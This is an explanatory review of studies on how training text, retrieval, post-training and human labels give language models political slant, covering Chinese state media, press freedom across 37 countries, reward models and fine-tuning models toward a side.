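OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so the researchers tested what the models had memorised to infer what it contained. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words most typical of state-coordinated media and a similar number typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase, at temperature zero. They counted a phrase as memorised if changing less than 40% of the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one.

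The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as those for ordinary web phrases. The state phrases should have been harder to guess, even though official slogans are repetitive. The researchers counted the different endings of each phrase's opening in a sample of CulturaX and found that about 6% of the state openings had only one ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary openings.

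The phrases circulate so widely that a model could have learned them without being trained on any scripted articles. The researchers also picked three-sentence passages at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these too, which is stronger evidence that their training data included such articles.

The team has since repeated the test on newer models, which complete far more of the phrases. Some of the increase may come from a change in the prompts. According to the companion page *Memorization Evidence*, the prompts were changed because some newer models, notably Gemini, otherwise commented on the text in English instead of continuing it. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within each model is more reliable, and the models still complete the state phrases at least as often.

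### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues used the same basic design as the experiments with partisan American text. They started from Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, and trained copies of it on up to 64,000 examples from one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news
- other news from state-controlled newspapers, with the same mix of broad topics, years and lengths
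- general web text from CulturaX of similar length, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media

Every copy then received the same fine-tuning on about 6,700 instructions, nearly all in English. Each copy answered 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, as did a Llama model that had received only the fine-tuning. For each question, GPT-4o chose the answer more favourable to China. If the earlier training had not changed a copy's slant, GPT-4o should choose that copy's answers about half the time.

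After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two training sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The table summarises the copies' answers to two questions at the end of training.

| Text added | Is China an autocracy? | Are local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power | To a certain extent |
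| General web text | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, in a multi-party system |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but many of the rules are unfair |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, the government ensures it |

The answer about a multi-party system is false, so the added text can produce errors as well as opinions. The win rate records how often an answer is more favourable but not by how much, so a slightly warmer tone counts the same as a reversal. When GPT-4o rated each answer on its own, scripted news again had the largest effect.

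The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. Among other languages, it was larger in Japanese than in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in English also became more favourable, though less so. Answers to questions about other countries changed much less in any language.

A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced similar results. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese. Post-training in a language may weaken what the model learned from earlier text in that language. This could matter for commercial chatbots, whose post-training probably includes a good deal of Chinese.

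This experiment, like those with partisan text, added its text late in training and in concentrated form. One of *Nature*'s referees objected that commercial corpora are far more mixed. The researchers replied that state text makes up a large share of real training text on leaders and institutions, but they agree that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism.

### State direction or simply Chinese text

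People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, even when officials don't tell them what to write. If so, training on any large collection of Chinese text could make a model more favourable to China. The experiment supports part of this explanation, since general web text also had an effect.

It also shows that the kind of Chinese text matters. Scripted news had a larger effect than other state-controlled news, although the two sets covered similar topics in the same years. The topic categories were as broad as "local politics", so scripted articles may still contain more about national leaders. But a general fondness for China among Chinese writers would not easily explain the difference.

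The comparison with general web text is weaker evidence. The researchers matched the web text to the scripted news only by length, so much of it is presumably unrelated to politics, and that alone could explain its smaller effect. State influence also shapes the web text, because China's censors remove criticism and leave the remaining text more favourable.

A better test would add Chinese-language political writing that the government doesn't control, such as Taiwanese news converted to simplified characters. Without it, the experiment measures what scripting adds to news the state already controls, so it cannot show how much of the difference between a chatbot's Chinese and English answers comes from the state.

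### The same question in two languages

If a chatbot draws more heavily on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5, in a preregistered study. They asked each question in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them in a single language without knowing which was which. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

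The researchers then used language models as judges to compare answers from four chatbots. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Opus judged the Claude models, so small differences between the two families mean little. Correcting the results against a sample of human judgments barely changed them.

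Chinese answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons, depending on the model and country, while answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. This fits the influence of state media, which generally portray Russia and North Korea as friendly countries. Patriotism among Chinese writers would not by itself explain the more favourable answers about North Korea.

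To test whether ordinary users would see this difference, the researchers took 822 questions and requests that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four chatbots again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat begin with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of these prompts, almost half asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and about 30% asked for information or an opinion. People who read such an essay could therefore encounter a favourable view without knowing that a chatbot or a government had influenced it.

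Like other tests of finished models, these audits can't show which stage of training caused the difference. A developer might have used different human labellers for Chinese. A chatbot might also infer a user's likely views from the language of the question and adapt its tone to them. The training experiment makes the influence of state text more plausible but does not rule out these alternatives.

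Every current model the team tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. These results come from a rerun described in *Model Audit* on the companion site. A panel of six language models judged the answers, which reduces the influence of any one judge.

A gap between languages is an incomplete measure of slant, however, because a model that praises a government in every language would show no gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, comes close to doing this. In a comparison of nine current models within each language, it was the most favourable to China in both languages. An older DeepSeek model, R1, gave more favourable answers than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts. Chinese regulation of the developer probably contributes to these favourable answers, along with the training text.

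### Press freedom in 37 countries

If control of the media shapes the answers, a similar pattern should appear outside China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's media policy could affect much of the text in that language. They asked four chatbots roughly 134 questions about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both the national language and English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual rating by Reporters Without Borders.

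The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its own language tended to be, compared with those in English. The pattern held with other measures of media freedom, and mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the language of comparison. Answers about the United States in the same 37 languages generally didn't show this pattern, so chatbots are not simply more favourable about everything in the languages of countries with low press freedom.

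In the countries with the freest media, the Claude models showed little difference between the languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the local language. This is probably the best evidence that the main cause isn't people everywhere writing more warmly about their own country in their own language, because Danish and Norwegian answers should then also favour Denmark and Norway. The researchers suggest that competition between news outlets encourages negative coverage. If so, the pattern comes partly from critical reporting where the press is free, and not only from official praise elsewhere.

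The team's rerun on current models gives a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries, so press freedom statistically accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries (the correlation squared). The extra country is China, whose figure comes from the separate Chinese-English audit, according to the companion page *Cross-National Audit*. Because China has little press freedom and the answers about it in Chinese are very favourable, including it may strengthen the correlation a little. The rerun also leaves out refusals, which the original study counted. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the results for these two models are based on rather different sets of questions.

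Press freedom may not be the only cause of the pattern, because countries with little press freedom also tend to differ from others in wealth, education and how much text they put online. The measure is also imperfect because some questions concern opposition leaders, and a favourable answer about one of them is not pro-government.

A smaller test with childhood vaccines avoids the question of political sympathy. The researchers asked three models in 56 languages when children should receive particular doses, and looked at 487 cases where a country's official age differs from the American one. GPT-4o gave the official age about 8% of the time for a country with 60% of the world's speakers of its language, and almost 17% of the time for a country with 98%. Official text seems to have more influence when few people elsewhere write in the language. Even so, the American schedule was the most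 common answer overall.

### State media from 136 countries

State outlets supply only a small part of China's web text because there is so much of it. Governments can supply a much larger share of the text in smaller languages, as Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for pages from state media sites and collected 118 million articles in 114 languages. About half are repeats from different crawls, which the researchers kept to show what models train on.

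| Language | Share of web pages from state media | Part of that share from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The category includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, so the last column matters. It also includes every government's outlets in a given language, so the Uyghur figure is not a measure of Chinese state media. The list of outlets includes Radio Free Asia, for example, which the United States funds.

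For Chinese, the share is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two corpora differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in counting methods. Li and colleagues count pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues include copied passages wherever they appear. The percentages for smaller languages may therefore also understate how much official text is in the training data.

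In the English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Some of this rise comes from a 2025 change in the ratings the researchers use, which moved the American government's international broadcasters from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to about 0.18% of all pages. The main change since 2024 is that independent outlets have blocked crawlers, as many private news sites have.

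### When a chatbot looks up its sources

State media can also affect an answer without being in the training text. Many chatbots search for documents when they receive a question and add what they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a test of 11 chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The chatbots repeated pro-China false claims in 33% of their answers to typical questions in Mandarin and 24% of those in English. NewsGuard attributes the difference to the sources and systems the chatbots use in each language. The test covered only ten claims, so a different selection could easily change the size of the gap.

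Li and colleagues isolated the effect of retrieved documents by changing them while keeping the models fixed. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using the languages of the countries that claim it. Articles from a country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims. English-language articles, which governments write mainly for foreign readers, had the strongest effect, even when the question was in another language. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because these articles are more partisan or because the models follow English text more readily.

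The researchers also report that state media made answers less factual, but they measure factuality by agreement with Wikipedia, and disagreeing with Wikipedia about a disputed border isn't always an error. Agreement fell in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and source, rose in 2 and stayed about the same in the other 6. Retrieving from Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8 cases, which is almost inevitable when answers are also scored against Wikipedia.

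In the most extreme condition, a model received only state media from the country whose language the question was in. An ordinary search would usually return a wider mix, though perhaps not in a language where one government publishes much of the news. When the models could draw on the state media of all the claimants, every model's answers became more consistent across languages, but they agreed least often with Wikipedia.

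## Comparing models before and after post-training

The experiment with Chinese scripted news suggests that post-training can weaken a slant a model learned from earlier text, but post-training could also strengthen a slant or create one. Researchers can test this by asking a base model and the chatbot built from it the same political questions. Both have the same pretraining, so any real difference in leaning must come from post-training. The comparison is difficult because base models are bad at answering questions.

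### A weak leaning or a poor test

Given a political question, a base model may answer it, add more questions or drift into an article on the subject. In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, ten times each. Most of the tests placed the chat models left of centre. On the political compass, for example, they averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one. The base models scored close to the centre, and their results were hard to tell apart from random answers.

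This suggests that the leaning comes from post-training, but Rozado calls the base model results inconclusive. The base models gave invalid replies 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the chat models, even though each prompt ended with a phrase that nudged the model to pick an option. The remaining replies were also hard to interpret. Rozado used a language model to match replies to the permitted answers, and in a sample its matches agreed with his own for 93% of the chat models' replies but only 56% of the base models'.

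Random answers pull any score towards the centre. Suppose a base model gives the left-leaning answer 70% of the time when it responds to the question, but half of its recorded answers are effectively random. The recorded share is then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%. Repeating the test many times makes the estimate of that 60% more precise but does not correct the 10-point error.

Rozado's later audit of 20 chat models also covered base models, which again scored near the centre on political questionnaires. In free text, however, their vocabulary, policy recommendations and tone towards public figures all leaned mildly left, which suggests that the questionnaires were at least partly responsible for the near-centre scores. *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, also by Rozado, reports the same pattern. Base models' recommendations for the European Union were mildly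 left of centre, and chat models' were further left. Incoherent text weakens these measures too, so the base models' true leaning could be stronger than it looks. The evidence favours a mild left lean over none, but it gives little idea of the size.

### American survey groups

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer letter as the next token, rather than collecting written replies. These probabilities can be measured even for a base model that would have wandered off the subject in a written reply. They then compared the probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

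Their score accounts for how far apart two answers are. Suppose a question has four options and everyone in a group answers "a great deal". A model that answers "a fair amount" is one step away, and one that answers "not at all" is three steps away. The researchers divide the average distance by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1, so the first model would score 0.67 and the second 0.

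The table gives the scores for three groups. The last column is the liberals' score minus the conservatives'.

| Model | Type | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ada | Base | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 | −0.012 |
| OpenAI text-ada-001 | Tuned | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.696 | −0.011 |
| OpenAI davinci | Base | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-001 | Tuned | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 | +0.008 |
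| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | Tuned | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | +0.019 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 | Tuned | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | +0.038 |
| AI21 j1-grande | Base | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta | Tuned | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | +0.008 |

Santurkar and colleagues conclude that base models best match moderates and people with low incomes, while OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback best match people who are liberal, well educated and well off. The match with liberals is clear only for the two newest tuned models. The small text-ada-001 was marginally closest to conservatives, and text-davinci-001 was closest to moderates. The researchers describe AI21's tuned model as similar to the base models, and it still matched moderates best. But its difference was 0.022 higher than j1-grande's, a slightly larger increase than the one from davinci to text-davinci-002.

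The table also shows that text-davinci-003 was further from liberals than davinci was, scoring 0.721 against 0.774, and its scores with the other groups fell more. This is mainly because it typically put more than 99% of the probability on one answer. Suppose 60% of liberals choose the first of two answers. A model that splits evenly scores 0.90 with them, while a model that gives the first answer 99% of the time scores 0.61. The measure therefore favours models that spread probability across the answers, and a base model can match every group fairly well without having absorbed anyone's opinions. Small differences between groups mean little for such a model, since random answers will be closer to whichever group is more evenly divided.

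When the researchers instead compared models with each group's most common answers, text-davinci-003 came close to the typical liberal and moderate views. Its approval of Joe Biden, for instance, was above 99%. This roughly matches the preference-training formula, which predicts that a majority view becomes almost unanimous. On religion, though, the model was closest to conservatives.

The choice of labellers might explain part of the shift. The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble the workers whom OpenAI described for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. Santurkar and colleagues do not conclude that the labellers caused the shift, because OpenAI has not published the labels behind its commercial models. The base models, which had no labellers, also matched older people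 poorly. Neither company fully described how it built its models, so a tuned model may differ from its supposed base in ways other than post-training.

### Whether a reward for truth favours the left

Preference training could also produce a leaning that no labeller intended. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model trained to favour true statements would also favour left-leaning ones.

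Researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. Three published reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements.

The researchers then trained their own reward models only on data about truthfulness. They used four datasets: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions designed to draw out falsehoods, and simple facts and falsehoods written by chatbots. Each training example paired a correct statement with an incorrect one. They trained three sizes of Pythia on each dataset, producing 12 reward models. Left-leaning statements received higher rewards than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12, and the gap was usually wider in the larger models.

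Fulay and colleagues checked two possible causes: political content in the training data and writing style. They found political content in about 2% of the examples in one dataset and less than 1% in the others, and removed it before training. Style could matter because if false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words such as "not", a reward model could penalise both for the wording. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar political pattern for the facts written by chatbots but not for the other three datasets, so wording probably explains only part of the result.

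The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that left-leaning statements score higher because they are true more often. Adding the effect for each topic to the overall effect gives a left-leaning gap of 0.23 on labour unions but only 0.07 on climate change, where the scientific evidence is much clearer. Right-leaning statements scored higher by 0.15 on the death penalty and by 0.03 on taxation. Most of the statements are also value judgements that nobody could verify.

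The political statements are a weak point because, as Fulay and colleagues acknowledge, a language model may have introduced its own bias into them. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that clean energy will create jobs, while the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market and waste money. A reward model that favours optimistic claims would appear left-leaning on such a pair, and a classifier limited to three-word sequences might not reveal why. The researchers also leave open whether rewarding truth produces a stronger left lean than rewarding something else. Training the same models with the "true" and "false" labels shuffled would help answer that.

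The left lean could also come from pretraining, because a reward model usually starts as a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study had found that a Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The 2026 paper found that Llama models generally gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and Gemma models to words about relationships, and that the underlying pretrained models differed in the same way.

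Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed during training, but closing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Fulay and colleagues' set of simple facts contained only 4,000 statements, so Pythia probably kept much of what it had learned in pretraining. Pythia's corpus leans left, although the model showed no significant stance on four of the eight policies that Ceron and colleagues tested. The values that Christian and colleagues compared, freedom and love, also don't correspond to the two sides of party politics. Still, because reward models can inherit values from pretraining, it is risky to attribute everything they favour to the labellers or to the idea of truth. A slant from pretraining can influence a chatbot through both the model being trained and the reward model that scores its answers.

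### Training a model to take a side

Developers can use post-training to set the direction of a model's political leaning. Rozado fine-tuned three copies of GPT-3.5, which was already a chat model. Rozado trained LeftWingGPT on 7.6 million tokens of text, including articles from The Atlantic and The New Yorker, excerpts from left-leaning authors, and left-leaning answers written by GPT-3.5. RightWingGPT was trained on 6.8 million tokens of equivalent right-leaning material, including text from National Review and the philosopher Roger Scruton. DepolarizingGPT was trained on text meant to combine the two sides. Rozado found that in all 11 tests, the first two copies moved to the intended sides and the third ended up nearer the centre. These datasets are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a modern pretraining corpus.

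DepolarizingGPT and the base models both score near the center, but for different reasons. Rozado explains that DepolarizingGPT gives moderate answers to most questions, while a base model's left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out. These two patterns can't be distinguished by a questionnaire's overall score.

In their PoliTune project, Agiza and colleagues found that raw partisan posts had little effect on a chatbot, but they also showed that a developer can easily make more effective data. They had Llama 3 70B discard posts that were irrelevant or did not fit the desired side. For each remaining post, the model then wrote an instruction and two new answers, one to be preferred in training and one to be rejected. In a right-leaning example, the instruction asks how the writer checks the credibility of sources. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the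 rejected one on The New York Times and the BBC.

Agiza and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B using 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning pairs of instructions and posts, plus 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning examples for preference training. They used a single graphics processor and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. For preference training they set β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, to 0.1, which leaves room for large shifts.

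GPT-4 rated the models' replies from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). After training on the right-leaning instructions, Llama's scores came close to 20. The preference data also moved both models to the right, and the left-leaning versions of the data moved Llama to the left. The direction of the change is clear, but the ratings are a poor guide to its size in ordinary use because they rest on five prompts about the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology, and the published list contains one of the prompts twice. Training on the posts also didn't reliably produce the intended slant, as a version of Mistral trained on left-leaning posts described itself as a libertarian.

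Tuning a model in English may change its politics in other languages too. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) first tested 15 chat models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Among the six models with reasonably stable answers, they found few differences between languages. They then made two preference datasets of 20,000 examples from statements in English-language party manifestos. One rewarded the model for agreeing or disagreeing with the statements as the left would, and the other as the right would. Training on either dataset moved Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B in the intended direction, by similar amounts in all five languages. The moves to the right were larger, probably because the models started on the left.

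If the same were true of Chinese, post-training in English would shift a chatbot's Chinese and English answers together, and the gap between them would more likely come from pretraining. But Weeber and colleagues tested only Western languages with plenty of training text, so their result doesn't show whether this holds for Chinese.

The tuned models were also asked to write short opinionated summaries on topics such as privatisation. Almost all of them still leaned left in these texts, including those tuned to the right, though those leaned left the least. The models had been trained by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, and this changed their answers to such statements much more than their free writing. A developer who checked only a questionnaire could easily overestimate how much the model's slant had changed.

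### Training a model to be even-handed

Developers of commercial chatbots also deliberately shape how their models handle politics. In 2025, Anthropic said it trains Claude not to reveal any party allegiance, and OpenAI said it treats a model presenting political opinions as its own as a fault. Such choices can change how openly a model shows a leaning, even if its pretraining text stays the same. They don't always succeed. Gab's chatbot Arya was meant to be conservative but still gave left-leaning answers.

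Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported results for the same model with and without its neutrality training, so the effect is hard to isolate. A project from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, makes this comparison on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the model to treat opposing subjects alike. They focused on differences that a reader of a single answer would not notice. For instance, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity on request, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered a narrower critique.

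A model can appear balanced by hedging on everything, since it then treats both sides equally. To prevent this, Phan and colleagues multiplied a balance score by a helpfulness score for half of the training prompts, so that a useless answer received no reward however balanced it was. For the other half, the reward depended only on the helpfulness score. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the scores in training, and GPT-5.5 judged the final results.

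| Model | Balanced rhetoric | Helpful to both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |

About 1,000 prompts were enough for this change. The comparison with the commercial models is less meaningful, since Phan and colleagues trained Qwen on the qualities they measured. The scores also measure symmetry rather than neutrality of opinion, as do Anthropic's paired prompts.

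### How much pretraining settles

Rozado's questionnaires and Santurkar and colleagues' davinci scores suggest that base models have almost no political leaning. The best evidence against this comes from Olmo 3, whose developer publishes a version of the model after every training stage. Ceron and colleagues gave each version 239 policy statements in 72 wordings and sampled 30 answers to each wording. The base model's stances pointed in the same directions as those of the later versions but were weaker, and on two of the eight policies they were not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining already establishes the match between the data and the answers.

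Both sides could be right if pretraining sets the direction of a model's political lean and post-training sets its strength. A small test would miss a weak lean in a base model, while thousands of answers could reveal it. The mild left lean in base models' free text also fits this explanation.

But the signal can become stronger after post-training without the leaning becoming stronger. In the invented example where half of the answers are random, a model that only learned to respond to the question would go from 60% to 70% left-leaning answers with no change in its political leaning. Comparing policies could help separate the two effects. If post-training only made answers more coherent, stances should strengthen by about the same factor on every policy. If it also taught political content, they should strengthen most on the five policies where the fine-tuning data lean more strongly than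 the pretraining text.

Olmo 3 is also a poor test of which stage determines the direction of its slant, because its pretraining and post-training data lean the same way on all eight policies. Even its base model was trained on some example instructions during midtraining.

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed the same model through its stages in more detail, using non-political choices. They asked for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, 30 times directly and in 30 everyday scenarios. They then scored each favourite choice by multiplying its share of direct answers by its share of scenario answers. They call a favourite "deep" if the model gives it in more than 65% of direct answers and its score is above 0.40, and "shallow" if it meets only the first condition. After supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 had a deep preference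 for the monarch butterfly, which it chose in all direct answers and 93% of scenarios, for a score of 0.93. Its preference for 42 as a random number was shallow, because it chose 42 in 73% of direct answers but only 13% of scenarios, for a score of about 0.09.

| Stage of Olmo 3 7B | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

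Nearly all the growth was in favourites that depend on the wording. Among the fine-tuned model's deepest favourites, 62% matched the pretrained model's top answer, compared with 21% of the shallowest. If political stances behave the same way, those that survive rewording are more likely to come from pretraining. However, choosing a butterfly is very different from choosing a tax policy, and more than a third of even the deepest favourites did not match the pretrained model's top answer.

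Post-training can also add a new tendency. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the training stages of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. The preference stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped during preference training. It hardly changed in Olmo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model trained in the same sequence of stages. The preference data for the Instruct model compare chat replies, while those for the Think model compare a strong model's reasoning with a weak one's. The content of the comparisons seems to matter more than whether a model undergoes preference training.

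It is therefore reasonable to say that pretraining set the direction of Olmo 3's slant and post-training set its strength, but this is not a general rule. RightWingGPT and the right-leaning PoliTune models are clear exceptions, and Weeber and colleagues' right-tuned models follow the pattern only in free writing. A stricter test would give the same ordinary post-training to two base models whose pretraining text leans in opposite directions. If both resulting chatbots leaned left, post-training would be setting the direction.

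## How labels and news summaries carry slant into applications

Developers also fine-tune language models for a single task, such as rating the emotion in a post or summarising a news article, usually on labels or summaries that people wrote. If those people share a political slant, the model can learn it along with the task. The partisan versions of RoBERTa that detected hate speech and misinformation all learned from the same labels, so those experiments did not test how the labels contribute to slant.

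### A Polish model that rates emotion

In *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025) audited a model that their own laboratory had built to measure emotion in Polish political texts. The laboratory had trained a Polish version of RoBERTa on social media posts by politicians, journalists, campaign groups and ordinary users. Twenty psychology students, about 24 years old on average, labelled 10,000 texts. Five of them, picked at random for each text, were told to rate the emotion they read in it on several scales, including valence. On test data, the model's valence scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the human ratings, so it worked well by the usual standard.

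The researchers then gave the model the names of 24 well-known politicians, both alone and inside neutral and politically charged sentences. A bare name expresses no emotion, so an unbiased model should score all the names about the same. The scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6 out of 100. To test whether the scores varied with political affiliation, the researchers ran regressions that predicted each politician's score from party alliance and gender. They weighted politicians by how often the training texts mentioned them, which excluded two who were never mentioned.

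They then removed the 459 training texts that named any of these politicians, less than 6% of the 7,999, and trained a second model. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that party and gender explained (R²).

| Test text | Original model | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Names alone | 66.5% | 42.1% |
| Names in neutral sentences | 52.0% | 22.4% |
| Names in political sentences | 66.2% | 10.4% |

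The first figure may be a misprint for 65.5%, which the paper gives elsewhere for the same regression and which better fits its other statistics.

All these percentages overstate how much the predictors explain, because a regression with five predictors and only 22 politicians will explain a good deal by chance. Random scores would give an R² of about 5/21, or 24%, on average. All three results for the original model were still statistically significant. None was significant after the removal, and the figures for both kinds of sentence were below that average.

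R² also measures how consistently the scores follow party, not how far apart they are. In political sentences, opposition politicians scored only 2.3 to 2.7 points higher than politicians from the ruling alliance. That gap hardly matters for a single post, but it matters more to a researcher who averages thousands of posts to compare how people talk about two parties, because averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same side.

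### Whether the annotators caused it

Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the annotators' political views most likely influenced their labels, and that the model learned the resulting slant. This is plausible, since earlier research they cite found that people coding political texts were more likely to read a sentence as supporting immigration if they believed it came from a left-wing party.

But removing a post removes its words as well as its label. If posts about the ruling alliance were angrier than posts about the opposition, the model could have learned to link the ruling politicians' names with anger even if the labels were accurate.

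The researchers reject this explanation because the average valence of the posts naming a politician did little to explain the model's score for that politician. But they calculated that average from the annotators' labels, which would also reflect any bias the annotators had, so the weak link counts against both explanations. It may also mean very little, because half of the politicians appeared in about eight posts or fewer, too few for a reliable average.

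The researchers' argument from disagreement has a similar problem. They take the annotators' only moderate agreement (0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect) as a sign that the bias was not in the texts. But a political bias survives the averaging of five ratings only if the annotators share it, and their disagreement is not evidence that they shared one.

The direction of the bias also does not match left-right politics neatly. The table gives the scores that the regressions predict for the bare name of a male politician from each alliance.

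| Alliance | Position | Original model | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Right | Right, in government | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| New Left | Left | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Third Way | Centre-right | 51.1 | 53.2 |
| Civic Coalition | Centre | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Confederation | Right to far right | 51.6 | 52.2 |

The original model gave its lowest score to the governing alliance and its highest to the Confederation, the opposition group furthest to the right. Removing the posts raised the governing alliance's score by about four points and barely changed the Civic Coalition's. The posts had apparently led the model to rate the government's politicians lower, rather than to favour the left.

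In the paper's 2024 preprint, Plisiecki and colleagues report a short questionnaire that 15 of the 20 annotators answered five months after the labelling. All 15 agreed that gay and lesbian people should be free to live as they wish. On whether the government should reduce income differences, five agreed, five disagreed and five took neither side. The model's output did not favour the New Left over the Confederation, although annotators with such progressive social views might be expected to. The researchers suggest that hostility to the government may have outweighed left-right views. The questionnaire had no question about attitudes to the government, so it can't confirm or rule out this explanation, and the posts themselves may well have been hostile to those in power.

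A better test would have annotators relabel the same posts with the politicians' names hidden, and the researchers could put the names back before training. If the gap between parties disappeared, the annotators' reactions to the names would be the cause. Training several models, each with a different 459 posts removed, would also help, because two training runs can differ by chance. The study is good evidence that the training data caused most of the bias, but much weaker evidence that the annotators' politics caused it.

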